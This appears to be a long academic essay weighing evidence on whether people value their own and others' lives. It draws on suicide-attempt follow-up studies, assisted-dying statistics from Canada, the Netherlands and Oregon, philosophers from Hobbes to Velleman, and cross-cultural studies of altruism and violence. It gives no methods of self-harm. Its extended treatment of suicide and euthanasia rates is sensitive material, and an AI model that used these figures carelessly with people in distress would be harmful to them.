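*Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) tested the belief that people who are stopped from dying by suicide in one place will simply try somewhere else. It traced 515 people whom others had stopped and 184 who had made attempts elsewhere. Their suicide rate was high compared with the general population's, but about 90% of them did not die by suicide or violence. If wanting to die showed a settled rejection of life, most of them would presumably have tried again until they died.

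Later reviews found similar results. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, combined 90 studies of people who had come to hospital after harming themselves. Within a year, a median of 16% had harmed themselves again non-fatally and 2% had died by suicide. After more than nine years, around 7% had died by suicide. People harm themselves for many reasons, so some of these patients had probably never wanted to die. But Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues (2022), in *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt*, counted only suicide attempts and found similar suicide rates across 41 studies: 2.8% after one year, 5.6% after five and 7.4% after ten.

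Such studies leave out everyone who died at their first attempt. Bostwick and colleagues (2016) tried to include them in *Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide*, which identified 1,490 residents of one American county whose first known attempt came to medical attention. Of these, 81 died by suicide during the study, 48 of them at the first attempt. Among the 1,442 who survived it, 33 later died by suicide, 27 of them within a year. The odds of later suicide were about a fifth as high for survivors with a follow-up psychiatric appointment as for the others. The study was observational, so the appointments may not explain the whole difference, but help seems to matter most in the first year. For some people the danger lasts much longer. In *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, a 37-year follow-up of 98 people, 13 died by suicide, eight of them at least 15 years after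 the original attempt.

Most survivors do not go on to die by suicide, but fewer are glad to have survived than popular accounts often suggest. *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (Henriques et al., 2005) analysed interviews with 393 people in hospital after attempts in the early 1970s. Of these, 35.6% were glad to be alive, 42.7% were ambivalent, and 21.6% wished they had died. Over the next five to ten years, eight of the 85 people who wished they had died (9.4%) died by suicide, compared with 12 of the other 308 (3.9%).

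The researchers approached these patients within a day or two of admission, when many were still severely depressed, and nobody asked them the same question a year later, so we don't know how many changed their minds. When the follow-up ended, 77 of the 85 had not died by suicide. This suggests that many did change their minds, but people can go on living from fear, habit or duty without caring whether they live. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, a smaller and more recent set of interviews, found much the same mixture. Of the 15 people in that study who had survived an attempt, ten were still torn between wanting to live and wanting to die, and three were disappointed to have survived and still wanted to die. Among the ten, the conflict often had to do with people close to them whom they felt responsible for.

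If 0.4% of people attempt suicide in a year and 21.6% of them afterwards wish they had died, then roughly 0.09% of the population, or fewer than one person in 1,000, attempts suicide and regrets surviving. Patients from one American hospital fifty years ago may not represent the world, and the estimate leaves out people who are indifferent to life but never attempt suicide. Still, it would have to be too low by a factor of more than fifty before survivors who regret surviving could refute the self-regarding claim on their own.

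### What a choice in a crisis can show

A suicide attempt is a choice, but it reveals less about what someone values if the person was choosing poorly. Psychologists have tested decision-making with games in which players must learn which options pay best. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Richard-Devantoy, Berlim and Jollant found that among people with mood disorders, those who had attempted suicide did worse on a gambling task than those who had not.

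In research summarised by NEJM Clinician, Dombrovski and colleagues studied how 260 middle-aged and older adults made decisions. The participants fell into four groups: people with depression who had made a serious suicide attempt, people with depression who had suicidal thoughts but had made no attempt, people with depression but no suicidal thoughts, and people with no psychiatric illness. In one task, participants chose repeatedly among three options and had to learn from the results which was most rewarding. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the size of the reward to separate what participants had learned from how they compared the options. Those who had attempted suicide learned less from recent results than the other groups did. They also took unusually long to decide between options of similar value and had more trouble telling the best option from the second best.

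A person who has trouble comparing two similar options in a game may also have trouble, in a crisis, comparing death with alternatives such as calling her sister or spending a week in hospital. If so, an attempt is weak evidence that she values her life less than relief from pain. But the tests came after the attempts, some long after, and playing for small rewards is very unlike a suicidal crisis. Even if her decision-making is poor, that doesn't show that she values her life. It only makes the attempt less reliable as evidence that she doesn't, and we would still need to find out what she cares about when she is choosing well.

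### Feeling like a burden and losing the fear of death

About 30% of people with suicidal ideation go on to make an attempt, according to *Longitudinal Development of Reasons for Living and Dying With Suicide Attempters*. The psychologist Thomas Joiner has offered an influential explanation of why some do and most don't. His interpersonal theory has three parts:

- People begin to want to die when they feel that they don't belong and believe that they are a burden on others. Either feeling can produce a passive wish to be dead. An active desire for suicide takes both at once, together with the belief that neither will change.
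- Wanting to die is not enough for a serious attempt, because people are naturally afraid of death and pain.
- Frightening or painful experiences can wear down that fear. The danger is greatest in someone who both wants to die and has lost much of the fear.

*Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients* (Bryan, 2023) groups Joiner's theory with others in which people move through stages of increasing risk, often starting from a desire for death. These theories fit people who plan over months better than those whose risk rises within minutes. In 2017, Chu and colleagues combined results from 122 samples and found that feelings of not belonging and of being a burden together predicted suicidal ideation, as Joiner had proposed. But the combined effect was modest, and some other combinations of the same factors predicted it about as well.

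Joiner's theory fits surprisingly well with the claim that people value the lives of others. A man may want to die partly because he thinks his family would be better off without him. In most such cases, the belief is badly mistaken and his death would do them lasting harm. But the belief could hardly make him want to die if he didn't care how they fared. On this reading, he wants to die partly because he values other people's lives and has a false belief about what would be good for them.

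However, Joiner's idea of feeling like a burden also includes self-hatred, so the man may want to escape the shame of needing help more than he wants to benefit anyone. Wanting to belong is ambiguous too, because a lonely person may want company without caring about anybody for their own sake. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to ask the man what he hopes will happen to his family, and whether it would still matter to him if he had no part in it.

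The theory also gives some support to the claim that people value their own lives. If a person has to lose the fear of death before making a serious attempt, then a drive to stay alive persists in most people who want to die. This is evidence that people value life in the thinnest sense, the one they share with mice. But a woman may be terrified of dying and still, on reflection, see nothing in her life worth keeping. Psychologists also need to measure fear separately, for instance with questionnaires about death and pain, because the explanation would be circular if they inferred the loss of fear from the attempt itself.

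### Whether the wish is really a rejection of life

Hobbes and Spinoza both denied that suicide comes from a person's own nature. A speaker in Hobbes's *Dialogue between a Philosopher and a Student of the Common Laws of England* cannot conceive how anyone could bear enough malice towards himself to kill himself, since everyone naturally aims at his own good and preservation. He concludes that we should presume anyone who does so was driven out of his mind by inner torment or dread of something worse than death. In *De Homine*, Hobbes conceded that when life is very painful and the pain has no quick end in sight, people can come to count death among the goods. This is much more plausible than his comparison of self-preservation to a falling stone, since circumstances don't change a stone's tendency to fall.

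A legal presumption can be reasonable if evidence can overturn it. Hobbes's presumption of madness can't be tested when the death is the only evidence for it. A defender could make it testable by saying what would show that a suicidal person was thinking clearly, and accepting the result. Research on decision-making in people who have attempted suicide is a start, but it finds differences between groups, and some people in the group that does worse on average will still do well.

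Spinoza described three ways in which outside causes lead to suicide. Someone may physically force a person to act against himself. A tyrant may order him to die, so that he accepts death to avoid something worse. Or hidden causes may affect his imagination and body so much that he takes on a nature contrary to his old one. The third best fits a suicidal crisis, and people who recover from severe depression often say that they weren't themselves at the time.

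It is unclear, though, which causes count as outside a person. Suppose a woman's depression runs in her family and returns every few years without any obvious trigger. The cause seems to be as much a part of her as her eyesight. Spinoza could define whatever works towards her destruction as foreign to her nature, but then no case could count against him. He would do better to name the outside causes in advance, such as bereavement, illness or abuse, and predict that the wish to die will fade as their effects weaken. The short episodes in the app study fit that prediction reasonably well, but the deaths 15 years after a first attempt fit it less well, unless new causes had appeared in the meantime.

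The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued in *The World as Will and Representation* that suicide is a sign of attachment to life. He thought that a person who kills himself wants life and is dissatisfied only with the conditions of his own. In Schopenhauer's view, rejecting life itself would mean turning away from its pleasures, but this person is trying to escape its suffering. Another person who texted the helpline put the same thought more simply, writing "I just want the pain to end".

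Many people in a crisis do seem to object to the conditions of their lives rather than to life itself, as Schopenhauer claimed. If so, they should want to live once those conditions improve enough. But this prediction can't be tested if "conditions" can include everything about a life. A man who is healthy, free of pain and among friends might still say that he would rather not exist. Schopenhauer could answer that the man objects to finding life empty, but then rejecting the conditions would be no different from rejecting life.

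More recent philosophers have questioned the link between wanting something and thinking it good. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker argued that tiredness, illness, apathy and despair can weaken a person's desire for something without making her think it any less good. A depressed mother may be sure that her life with her children is worth living and still have no wish to go on living.

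In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), David Velleman rejected the old view that people desire things only because they see them as good in some way. He argued that a self-destructive mood is partly a tendency to want things that one thinks of as harmful. On his view, a person may want to die without judging that death would be good for her. On the older view, she must see something good in death, such as relief, but she can still think that her life has value. On either view, wanting to die doesn't entail that she places no value on her life.

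Stocker and Velleman therefore give the best reasons for not inferring that people who want to die don't value their lives. But they don't show how often people want to die while still valuing their lives. Depression often changes people's judgements along with their desires, and the patients in the study by Henriques and colleagues who wished they had died were also markedly more hopeless than the rest. Many of them probably believed, at the time, that their lives were not worth living. If a defender of the universal claim insists that they judged otherwise deep down, the claim becomes impossible to refute. It is fairer to ask what each of them thinks after recovering, and to judge recovery by a standard that doesn't depend on the answer.

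## Considered choices to die

A woman with incurable cancer asks her doctor in March for help to die. She still wants it in May, after discussing it with a second doctor and with her children. Research on short suicidal episodes has little bearing on her case, because her wish has outlasted such an episode and she has thought about it carefully. People like her challenge the claim that everyone values their own life more seriously than people in a crisis do, because they seem to endorse their wish to die.

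### Assisted dying in Canada, the Netherlands and Oregon

In some places a doctor may legally end such a patient's life at her request, or help her end it herself. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) covers deaths in 2024. Those were still the latest available figures in June 2026, according to Ireland's *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* (2026). The Dutch health minister, Hermans, gave parliament the 2025 figures in *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026). Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) also covers 2025.

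| Place and year | Assisted deaths | Share of all deaths | Must the patient be close to death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 | 16,499 | 5.1% | No, but 95.6% were |
| Netherlands, 2025 | 10,341 | 6.0% | No |
| Oregon, 2025 | 400 | 1.0% | Yes, within six months |

In any one year, these deaths involve a tiny part of the population. But if the Dutch rate stayed where it is, about 6% of people there would eventually die this way, which exceeds the 5% of exceptions that a 95% threshold allows. So if every assisted death counts as an exception, the claim that nearly everyone values their life right up to the end is already false in the Netherlands.

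Most of these people were very ill, though. More than 85% of the Dutch cases involved common physical conditions such as cancer, according to NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year* (2026). Elsewhere, the reasons doctors recorded were mostly about what patients could no longer do. In Oregon, 89% were losing autonomy and 89% were less able to do things that made life enjoyable, while only 37% had poorly controlled pain or feared they would. Canadian practitioners cited the loss of meaningful activities in 95.1% of cases where death was near.

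Those answers suggest that the patients had valued life for what was in it, which is enough for the claim that people value their own lives. But they are summaries by doctors, who could tick several boxes and in Canada most often ticked six. Oregon's doctors referred only two of that year's patients for psychological or psychiatric evaluation, so the figures can't rule out depression in some of the others.

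Many patients were also thinking of other people. Practitioners recorded a feeling of being a burden in about half of the Canadian cases, though almost never as the only source of suffering. As with suicidal people who feel like a burden, this may reflect shame as much as concern for the family. In *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, which review every reported Dutch case, the coordinating chair mentions patients' distress at having to leave a partner or child behind. This distress is easier to interpret as concern for others, since a patient who valued nobody else's life would be unlikely to feel it.

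### How stable the requests are

Patients in Canada rarely withdraw requests for assisted dying, which suggests that these requests reflect a settled choice more than a prolonged crisis. Of the 22,535 requests that ended in 2024, patients withdrew 692, or about 3%, including 68 immediately before the procedure. The most common reason was that the patient had accepted another way to relieve their suffering.

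But another 4,017 people died of other causes first, and 1,661 of those had never chosen a date. Health Canada suggests that approval may itself relieve distress by giving patients a sense of control. In Oregon, at least 100 of the 637 people who received a prescription in 2025 never used it and died of other causes. Some of them probably wanted the prescription mainly to have the option of dying.

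Wishes to die are less stable before anyone makes a formal request. Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel interviewed 988 terminally ill Americans for *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Terminally Ill Patients and Their Caregivers* (2000). About one in ten were seriously considering euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves. When the researchers returned some months later, half of those patients had changed their minds, and almost as many others had begun to consider it. Chochinov and colleagues, in *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999), asked 168 cancer patients to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. Most changes were small, but each patient's largest change within twelve hours was, on average, about 33 points.

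A formal request that has passed assessment is therefore better evidence of a settled choice than a remark at the bedside, though the choice may not have lasted long. In Oregon, the median time from first request to death was 24 days in 2025. A patient with three months to live can't meet a test that requires a year of indifference to life, so using that test would make the self-regarding claim too easy to defend. A better test would be whether she'd accept a healthy year if medicine could offer one.

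### When death is not near

The question of a healthy year is harder for people who might otherwise live for decades. In Canada, 732 of the people who received assistance in dying in 2024 were not close to a natural death. About a third of them had lived with a serious condition for more than ten years, and practitioners cited isolation or loneliness for 44.7% of them, twice the rate among those close to death.

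In 2025, 174 people in the Netherlands died with assistance because of psychiatric conditions, 19 of them under 30. The total was 219 the year before. Canada does not yet allow assisted death when mental illness is the only condition. The Government of Canada's *Medical assistance in dying* gives 17 March 2027 as the date this would change, but a parliamentary committee has recommended an indefinite delay, as Vachon noted in *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning* (2026).

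Requests for euthanasia from psychiatric patients are difficult to classify because a wish to die can be a symptom of the illness, but some are well considered. Thienpont and colleagues, in *Euthanasia Requests, Procedures and Outcomes for 100 Belgian Patients Suffering from Psychiatric Disorders* (2015), followed patients whose suffering had not responded to treatment. Doctors accepted 48 of the requests and carried out 35. Eight of the other 13 patients had also made considered requests, but they postponed or cancelled the procedure because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living.

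Another 475 Dutch patients had an accumulation of age-related conditions. The Dutch also speak of a "completed life", meaning that an old person feels finished with living, whether or not they are ill. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that this is not enough, because the suffering must come mainly from a recognised medical condition. In practice, the boundary is hard to draw, and VVD members of the Dutch parliament have asked how the category of accumulated age-related conditions would relate to a proposed law on helping older people to die at their request.

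If all the psychiatric and old-age cases counted as exceptions, they would make up only 0.4% of Dutch deaths, but this figure excludes people whose requests doctors refused. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie have no figures on refusals but report that refusals may outnumber approvals.

A survey gives a better idea of how many people such a count would miss. For *Prevalence and Characteristics of Older Adults with a Persistent Death Wish Without Severe Illness* (2020), Hartog and colleagues received answers from 21,294 Dutch people aged 55 and over. About 1.25% had a persistent wish to die without being severely ill, and fewer than 0.2% wished to end their lives. For *Ready to Give Up on Life* (2015), Van Wijngaarden, Leget and Goossensen interviewed 25 older people who felt that their lives were complete. Their accounts sounded less like completion than like loneliness, tiredness,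 fear of dependence and the pain of no longer mattering to anyone. In a later paper, the same researchers found that many felt detached from life but were still attached to it.

### Dying for other people

In January 1982, an airliner crashed into the icy Potomac River in Washington. A bank examiner named Arland Williams was among the six people still alive in the water. When a helicopter lowered a line to him, he passed it to someone else, and he did the same when the helicopter came back. He drowned before it could return for him.

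The French sociologist Émile Durkheim would have called this a suicide. In *Suicide* (1897), he defined suicide as any death that results from something the victim does, or fails to do, knowing it will kill him. The definition ignores the person's aim, so it covers soldiers and martyrs too. Durkheim thought suicide rates depended on how tightly people were bound to their society, and he called a suicide "altruistic" when the bond was so tight that the individual counted for little. His examples included widows expected to die with their husbands. He used the same idea to explain why soldiers in European armies killed themselves more often than civilians. He argued that dislike of army life was a poor explanation, because the rate rose with length of service and was high among men who had chosen to re-enlist.

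Durkheim's word "altruistic" is misleading here. A widow who dies because her neighbours would otherwise despise her may not be doing it for anyone's good, and she may badly want to live. Her death shows the power of the group over her. A death supports the claim that people value the lives of others only if the person died because he cared what happened to someone else.

It also matters whether someone who dies for others intends to die or only accepts that he will. Williams did not plan to die. He wanted the others out of the river, and he would have grabbed the line if the helicopter had come back in time. In 1912, Captain Lawrence Oates, crippled by frostbite on the way back from the South Pole, walked away from his companions so that they could travel faster without him. His death was closer to a means, because they would not have left him behind while he lived. Many philosophers, following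 Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, think this difference affects whether an act is permissible, but it matters less to what the two men valued. Both put other people's lives above their own, and neither gave any sign of thinking his own worthless. A patient who asks for assisted dying also usually intends death as a means, but to her own relief, so her death is weaker evidence about how much she values other people.

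Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish priest imprisoned at Auschwitz, had slightly longer to think than Williams. In 1941, after guards picked ten prisoners to die, one of them cried out for his wife and children, and Kolbe asked to take his place. The man survived the war. Kolbe barely knew him and gained nothing from the man's survival, which makes this a very clear case of valuing another person's life for its own sake.

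Most people who risk their lives to save others decide quickly. For *Risking Your Life Without a Second Thought* (2014), Rand and Epstein collected statements from 51 people who had received medals for such rescues, and readers rated the decisions as mostly quick and intuitive. If a few minutes of wanting to die don't show that a person has stopped valuing her own life, a few seconds of courage don't show a lasting care for other people. Better evidence is whether rescuers still endorse what they did after they have had time to feel the fear, which is the same standard that applies to survivors of a suicidal crisis. This evidence is available only for rescuers who survived.

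Martyrs vary more than rescuers do. Thomas More accepted death but tried to avoid it. He refused to swear an oath recognising Henry VIII's claims over the English church, but kept silent about his reasons for more than a year, hoping that silence would protect him. Ignatius, a bishop of Antioch in the early second century, wrote to the Christians of Rome begging them not to save him, because he longed to reach God by dying. His letter is little evidence against the other-regarding claim, but it isn't much evidence for it either, since he wasn't dying to save anyone. A bomber who dies in order to kill strangers may love his own people and place no value on his victims' lives. The other-regarding claim can include him because it requires only that people value *some* others, which makes it a weak claim.

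### What the Stoics, Hume and Kant thought life was worth

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, held that virtue is the only good. They classed life with health and money as "preferred indifferents", things that a sensible person chooses over their opposites but that don't make anyone's life better. In *On Ends*, Cicero reported their view that whether a person should stay alive depends on the balance of natural advantages, such as health, over their opposites. A wise man may therefore have reason to end his life even though he is happy, and a fool may have reason to go on living even though he is miserable.

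The Roman Stoic Seneca wrote in his letters that living well is good, but merely living is not. If he faced incurable pain, he would end his life because the pain would hinder everything he lived for, not because it hurt. On this view, life is valuable mainly as the opportunity to live well. But Seneca also wrote that when he was young and ill and thought of ending his life, he stayed alive out of concern for his elderly father, who could not have borne the loss. He added that continuing to live can itself be an act of courage.

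David Hume's essay *Of Suicide*, published in 1777, after his death, argues that suicide need not break a duty to God, to other people or to oneself. If it is wrong to interfere with nature by shortening a life, he said, it must also be wrong to interfere by saving one. He argued that someone who dies does society no harm but only stops doing it good, and that a person need not do a small good for others if it means great harm to himself. He also thought that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than not existing.

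On this view, life has instrumental value, which it can lose. Hume also made the factual claim that "no man ever threw away life, while it was worth keeping", because people fear death too much to give up life for small reasons. The evidence on suicidal crises refutes this claim, since many attempts follow only minutes of thought. He was also wrong to suggest that a death does no harm to those left behind. His argument is much stronger for the woman with cancer than for suicide in general.

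Immanuel Kant condemned suicide, but his reasons do not require life to be good in itself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagined a man who decides to shorten his life because he expects more trouble than pleasure from it. Kant objected that self-love, whose natural purpose is to keep people alive, would then be destroying life, and that a law of nature could not contradict itself in this way. This argument is weak, since a feeling that usually preserves life might end it in special circumstances without contradiction.

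Kant also argued that a person who ends his life to escape suffering uses himself merely as a means to a tolerable condition. On this view, a person's capacity to reason and set ends has final value, and life matters because that capacity depends on it. Kant therefore left room for dying honourably. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he asked, without answering, whether someone who goes to certain death to save his country commits suicide. David Velleman took the argument further in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999). He rejected dying merely because the harms of living outweigh the benefits, but thought it could be justified when a person can no longer live with dignity in Kant's sense, as a rational agent. When Oregon's forms record that a patient feared a "loss of dignity", the patient may have meant something much more ordinary, such as needing help to wash.

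The *Groundwork* also contains a harder case for the claim that people universally value their own lives than any of the deaths above. Kant described a man who is so unhappy that he wishes for death but preserves his life from duty, without loving it. He endorses staying alive but does not care about his life, so he does not meet the definition of valuing it. Mortality statistics would not identify him, because he does not end his life.

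### "Life, but not this life"

Defenders of the self-regarding claim often reply that people who choose assisted dying do value life, but not the life they have left. This reply is fair for the woman with cancer, because her illness explains her choice and doctors can identify the illness without knowing what she chose. If a new drug gave her a good year, she would very probably take it. The Canadians who withdrew their requests after finding other relief behaved as these defenders would expect.

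In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Some matter to a person only if they are going to be alive anyway, such as a hospital patient's desire for a softer pillow. Others, which Williams called categorical, give a person a reason to be alive at all, such as wanting to finish a book or raise a child. The woman with cancer may still have many categorical desires that her illness prevents her from fulfilling. Williams contrasted such frustration with the boredom of Elina Makropulos, a character in a Czech play who has lived for 342 years in good health. She is so bored that she refuses the elixir that would keep her alive.

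No cure would help Elina. A defender of the claim that everyone values their own life can't just say that she would value hers if she wanted things again, because anyone would want to live if their desires were changed enough. The defender has to name a change in a person's circumstances that would make her want to live while leaving her character and aims as they are. For the lonely old people in the Dutch interviews, the obvious changes are having company and being needed by somebody, which would be worth offering whatever they showed about human nature. An old man who had both, along with his health, and after a year still calmly preferred not to live would be a real exception.

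Severe mental illness makes the test much harder to apply, because it can change a person's aims as well as her circumstances. Recovery would settle the question for many patients, but Dutch law allows assistance in dying only when there is no reasonable alternative, so doctors have already concluded that the patients who receive it are very unlikely to recover.

Even where the reply is fair, it changes Hart's claim that the overwhelming majority of people wish to live even in great misery. The defender says only that they wish to live if their lives contain enough of what they care about. People differ widely over how much is enough. Most patients with terminal cancer, even in the Netherlands, die without asking a doctor to end their lives.

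## Whose lives people value: kin, group, strangers and enemies

Kolbe gave his life for a man he barely knew, which is far more than the other-regarding claim expects of anybody. That claim comes in at least four strengths, the last of them close to Aquinas's view that all people naturally love one another:

- Nearly everyone values the lives of some others, usually relatives and friends.
- Nearly everyone values the lives of people in their own group, such as a village, a nation or a religion, including members they have never met.
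- Nearly everyone values the lives of strangers with whom they have no such tie.
- Nearly everyone values everybody's life, including an enemy's.

None of these requires people to value all lives equally, but each requires them to care about the others for their own sake.

### Family and community

Anthropologists would probably have noticed any society where people thought it good to neglect their relatives. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for such societies in the records of 60 societies across six regions of the world. In each, a trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed for more than a year. The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, helping one's group and returning favours. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable to cooperation. The exception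 came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance.

Helping kin appeared as a good thing in 47 of the 60 societies and helping the group in 44. For the other societies, the paragraphs contained no clear judgement either way. This may reflect what the ethnographers recorded more than what people valued, since the researchers tended to find more of the seven values in societies with more written material.

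In *Moral universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value. This method detected family values in 80% of the societies and group loyalty in 90%. These figures are too high. In the original 60 societies, the same method detected group loyalty in 95%, while human readers had found it in 73%. The extension is more useful for comparing the additional societies with the original 60, and the two groups looked much alike.

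Both surveys cover what societies praise, and a society may praise care for frail relatives partly because some people neglect them. Both also count some violence as cooperation. Curry's team classed avenging a relative's death as helping kin, and going to war to defend the group as helping the group. An earlier survey they cite found that people considered family vengeance legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and a moral duty in 38. A man who kills to avenge his brother presumably valued his brother's life, but the killing is poor evidence that people value lives in general.

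Loyalty also seems to weaken as the group gets larger. Curry and colleagues report at least moderate loyalty to the local community in 77 of 83 cultures, but to the wider society in only 60 of 84.

The Waorani of the Ecuadorian Amazon may be an exception even to concern for family. The review *Psychopathy to Altruism* (2018) contrasts them with the peaceful Semai of Malaysia and repeats a report that Waorani in danger saved themselves rather than help their own families. But people who run from a raid may still grieve for those they leave behind. The Waorani also fought long vendettas over dead relatives, which would be hard to explain if nobody's life mattered to them. Killings fell steeply within a few years of their first peaceful contact with missionaries in the late 1950s, so their violence probably depended more on their circumstances than on any inability to care.

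None of these surveys counted individuals, so they can't show whether 95% of people care about somebody. Everyday behaviour is better evidence. Most adults in every known society help to bring up children, keep friends and mourn the dead, who can no longer do anything for them. Few people seem to lack such concern altogether, though some with psychopathy may.

### Sharing with strangers and hurting them

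Economists study concern for others with games played for real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any amount, so a selfish first player would offer almost nothing. For *“Economic Man” in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran this and similar games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Selfishness alone did not explain how people played in any of these societies. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

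A player may make a generous offer only because they expect a stingy one to be rejected. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau, people sometimes refused even offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt. Play often followed local habits like this one, and Henrich and colleagues found that individual differences in wealth, age or sex explained little of how people played. Players didn't know who their partners were, only that they came from the same community. So the games suggest concern for the group, or at least respect for its rules, more than concern for outsiders. The games also put only a day or two's wages at stake, far less than a person's life.

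In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues divided 160 adults into anonymous pairs. One member of each pair, the decider, made about 150 choices between more money with more mildly painful electric shocks and less money with fewer. The decider always got the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in half the choices and to the partner in the other half. The choices were secret, and the researchers carried out one of them at the end.

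In the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, participants choosing between money and electric shocks gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare a stranger. To accept an extra shock, they wanted 30p if they would receive it and 50p if the stranger would. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports a similar difference, of about 10p per shock, in people who had taken a placebo.

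When the same deciders could give some of their winnings to charity at the end, they gave only 20% on average, so their earlier choices don't show that people value strangers more than themselves. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, confirmed that people give up money to spare others pain, but found them distinctly unwilling to accept pain themselves for someone else's benefit.

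The effect also depends on how the money enters the choice. Researchers in this field describe a decider with a number κ between 0 and 1. If the more painful option brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, its advantage is

(1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

so a decider with κ = 0 cares only about money and one with κ = 1 only about shocks. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found that κ was higher for a stranger's shocks than for the decider's own when the decider stood to gain money. When the decider was trying to avoid losing money, the difference disappeared. In a second study, a dose of the hormone oxytocin restored it, and also made people more likely to see the task as harming someone.

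These results are compatible if people are reluctant to profit from hurting a stranger but have no strong wish to make strangers' lives go better. This reluctance is a real form of concern, since nobody was watching and the people deciding had nothing to fear. But it is narrower than valuing a stranger's life, and it is about brief pain rather than death.

The concern also falls with distance. Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Social discounting of pain*, asked 67 people to make imaginary choices about painful medical procedures for themselves and for people closer to or further from them. Participants cared more about pain in those closest to them than about their own, but this concern dropped steeply as the other person became more distant. The researchers modelled the weight of another person's pain, compared with one's own, as

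θ / (1 + Kd),

where d is social distance, θ sets the general level of concern and K how fast it falls. For illustration, suppose that θ is 1.5 and K is 0.05. Pain at distance 1 then counts about 1.4 times as much as one's own, pain at distance 10 counts the same, and pain at distance 100 counts a quarter as much. The formula never gives a weight of exactly zero, but that comes from the curve the researchers chose, and is not evidence that people care a little about everyone.

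### What ordinary people do

In July 1942, the roughly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 were ordered to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. Most of the men were middle-aged and came from Hamburg, and the Nazis had not picked them for cruelty. Their commander offered to excuse any older man who didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. The battalion killed around 1,500 people that day. The historian Christopher Browning estimated in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the shooting found a way to avoid it.

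Ordinary people also committed infanticide where custom allowed it. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson searched records from the same 60 societies that Curry's team later studied, and found accounts of when people killed newborns in 35 of them. Common reasons were that the baby was deformed or very ill, that the wrong man had fathered it, or that the mother couldn't cope, for instance because she had twins or no husband. Some of these societies must also be among the 47 where people thought it good to help their relatives.

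Most people alive today will never do anything like this, but nearly all of them ignore deaths far away. Nearly five million children under five die each year, many from illnesses that are cheap to prevent or treat, and most people who could afford to help give little or nothing. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied American television coverage of about 5,000 natural disasters. They estimated that a food shortage has to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of making the news. The American government was also less likely to send help when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games, which displaced it from the news.

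Distance affects moral judgement as well as attention. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. Five of the seven societies were small-scale, so the pattern isn't confined to large societies with mass media.

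These failures limit the other-regarding claim more than any rare disorder could, because a rare disorder adds only a few exceptions. If most ordinary men would shoot villagers when ordered to, or if most people barely register the deaths of strangers, then most people are exceptions to the stronger versions of the claim. A defender of the claim cannot call these people ill, since the policemen were as healthy as their neighbours. But the failures hardly affect the weakest version. Many of the policemen had wives and children at home, and a mother who killed one twin may have done it to keep the other alive.

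### Outweighed, ignored or hated

A person who kills someone may still have valued that person's life. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 visitors to a website responded to three versions of the trolley dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the first version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one worker, and averaged across countries, 81% of respondents said he should. In the second, the side track leads back to the five, but the one worker's body would stop the trolley, and 72% approved. In the third, the bystander has to push a large man into the trolley's path to stop it, and 51% approved. Approval followed the same order in all 42 countries. The visitors were volunteers, about a third of them young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not represent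 their countries.

Hardly any of the 81% who would divert the trolley can have wanted the one worker dead. They thought five lives outweighed his. A person *disvalues* someone's life if she would want him dead even when his death helped no one. Most people who would divert the trolley would be delighted to learn that the five had already jumped clear, because then the one worker would not have to die.

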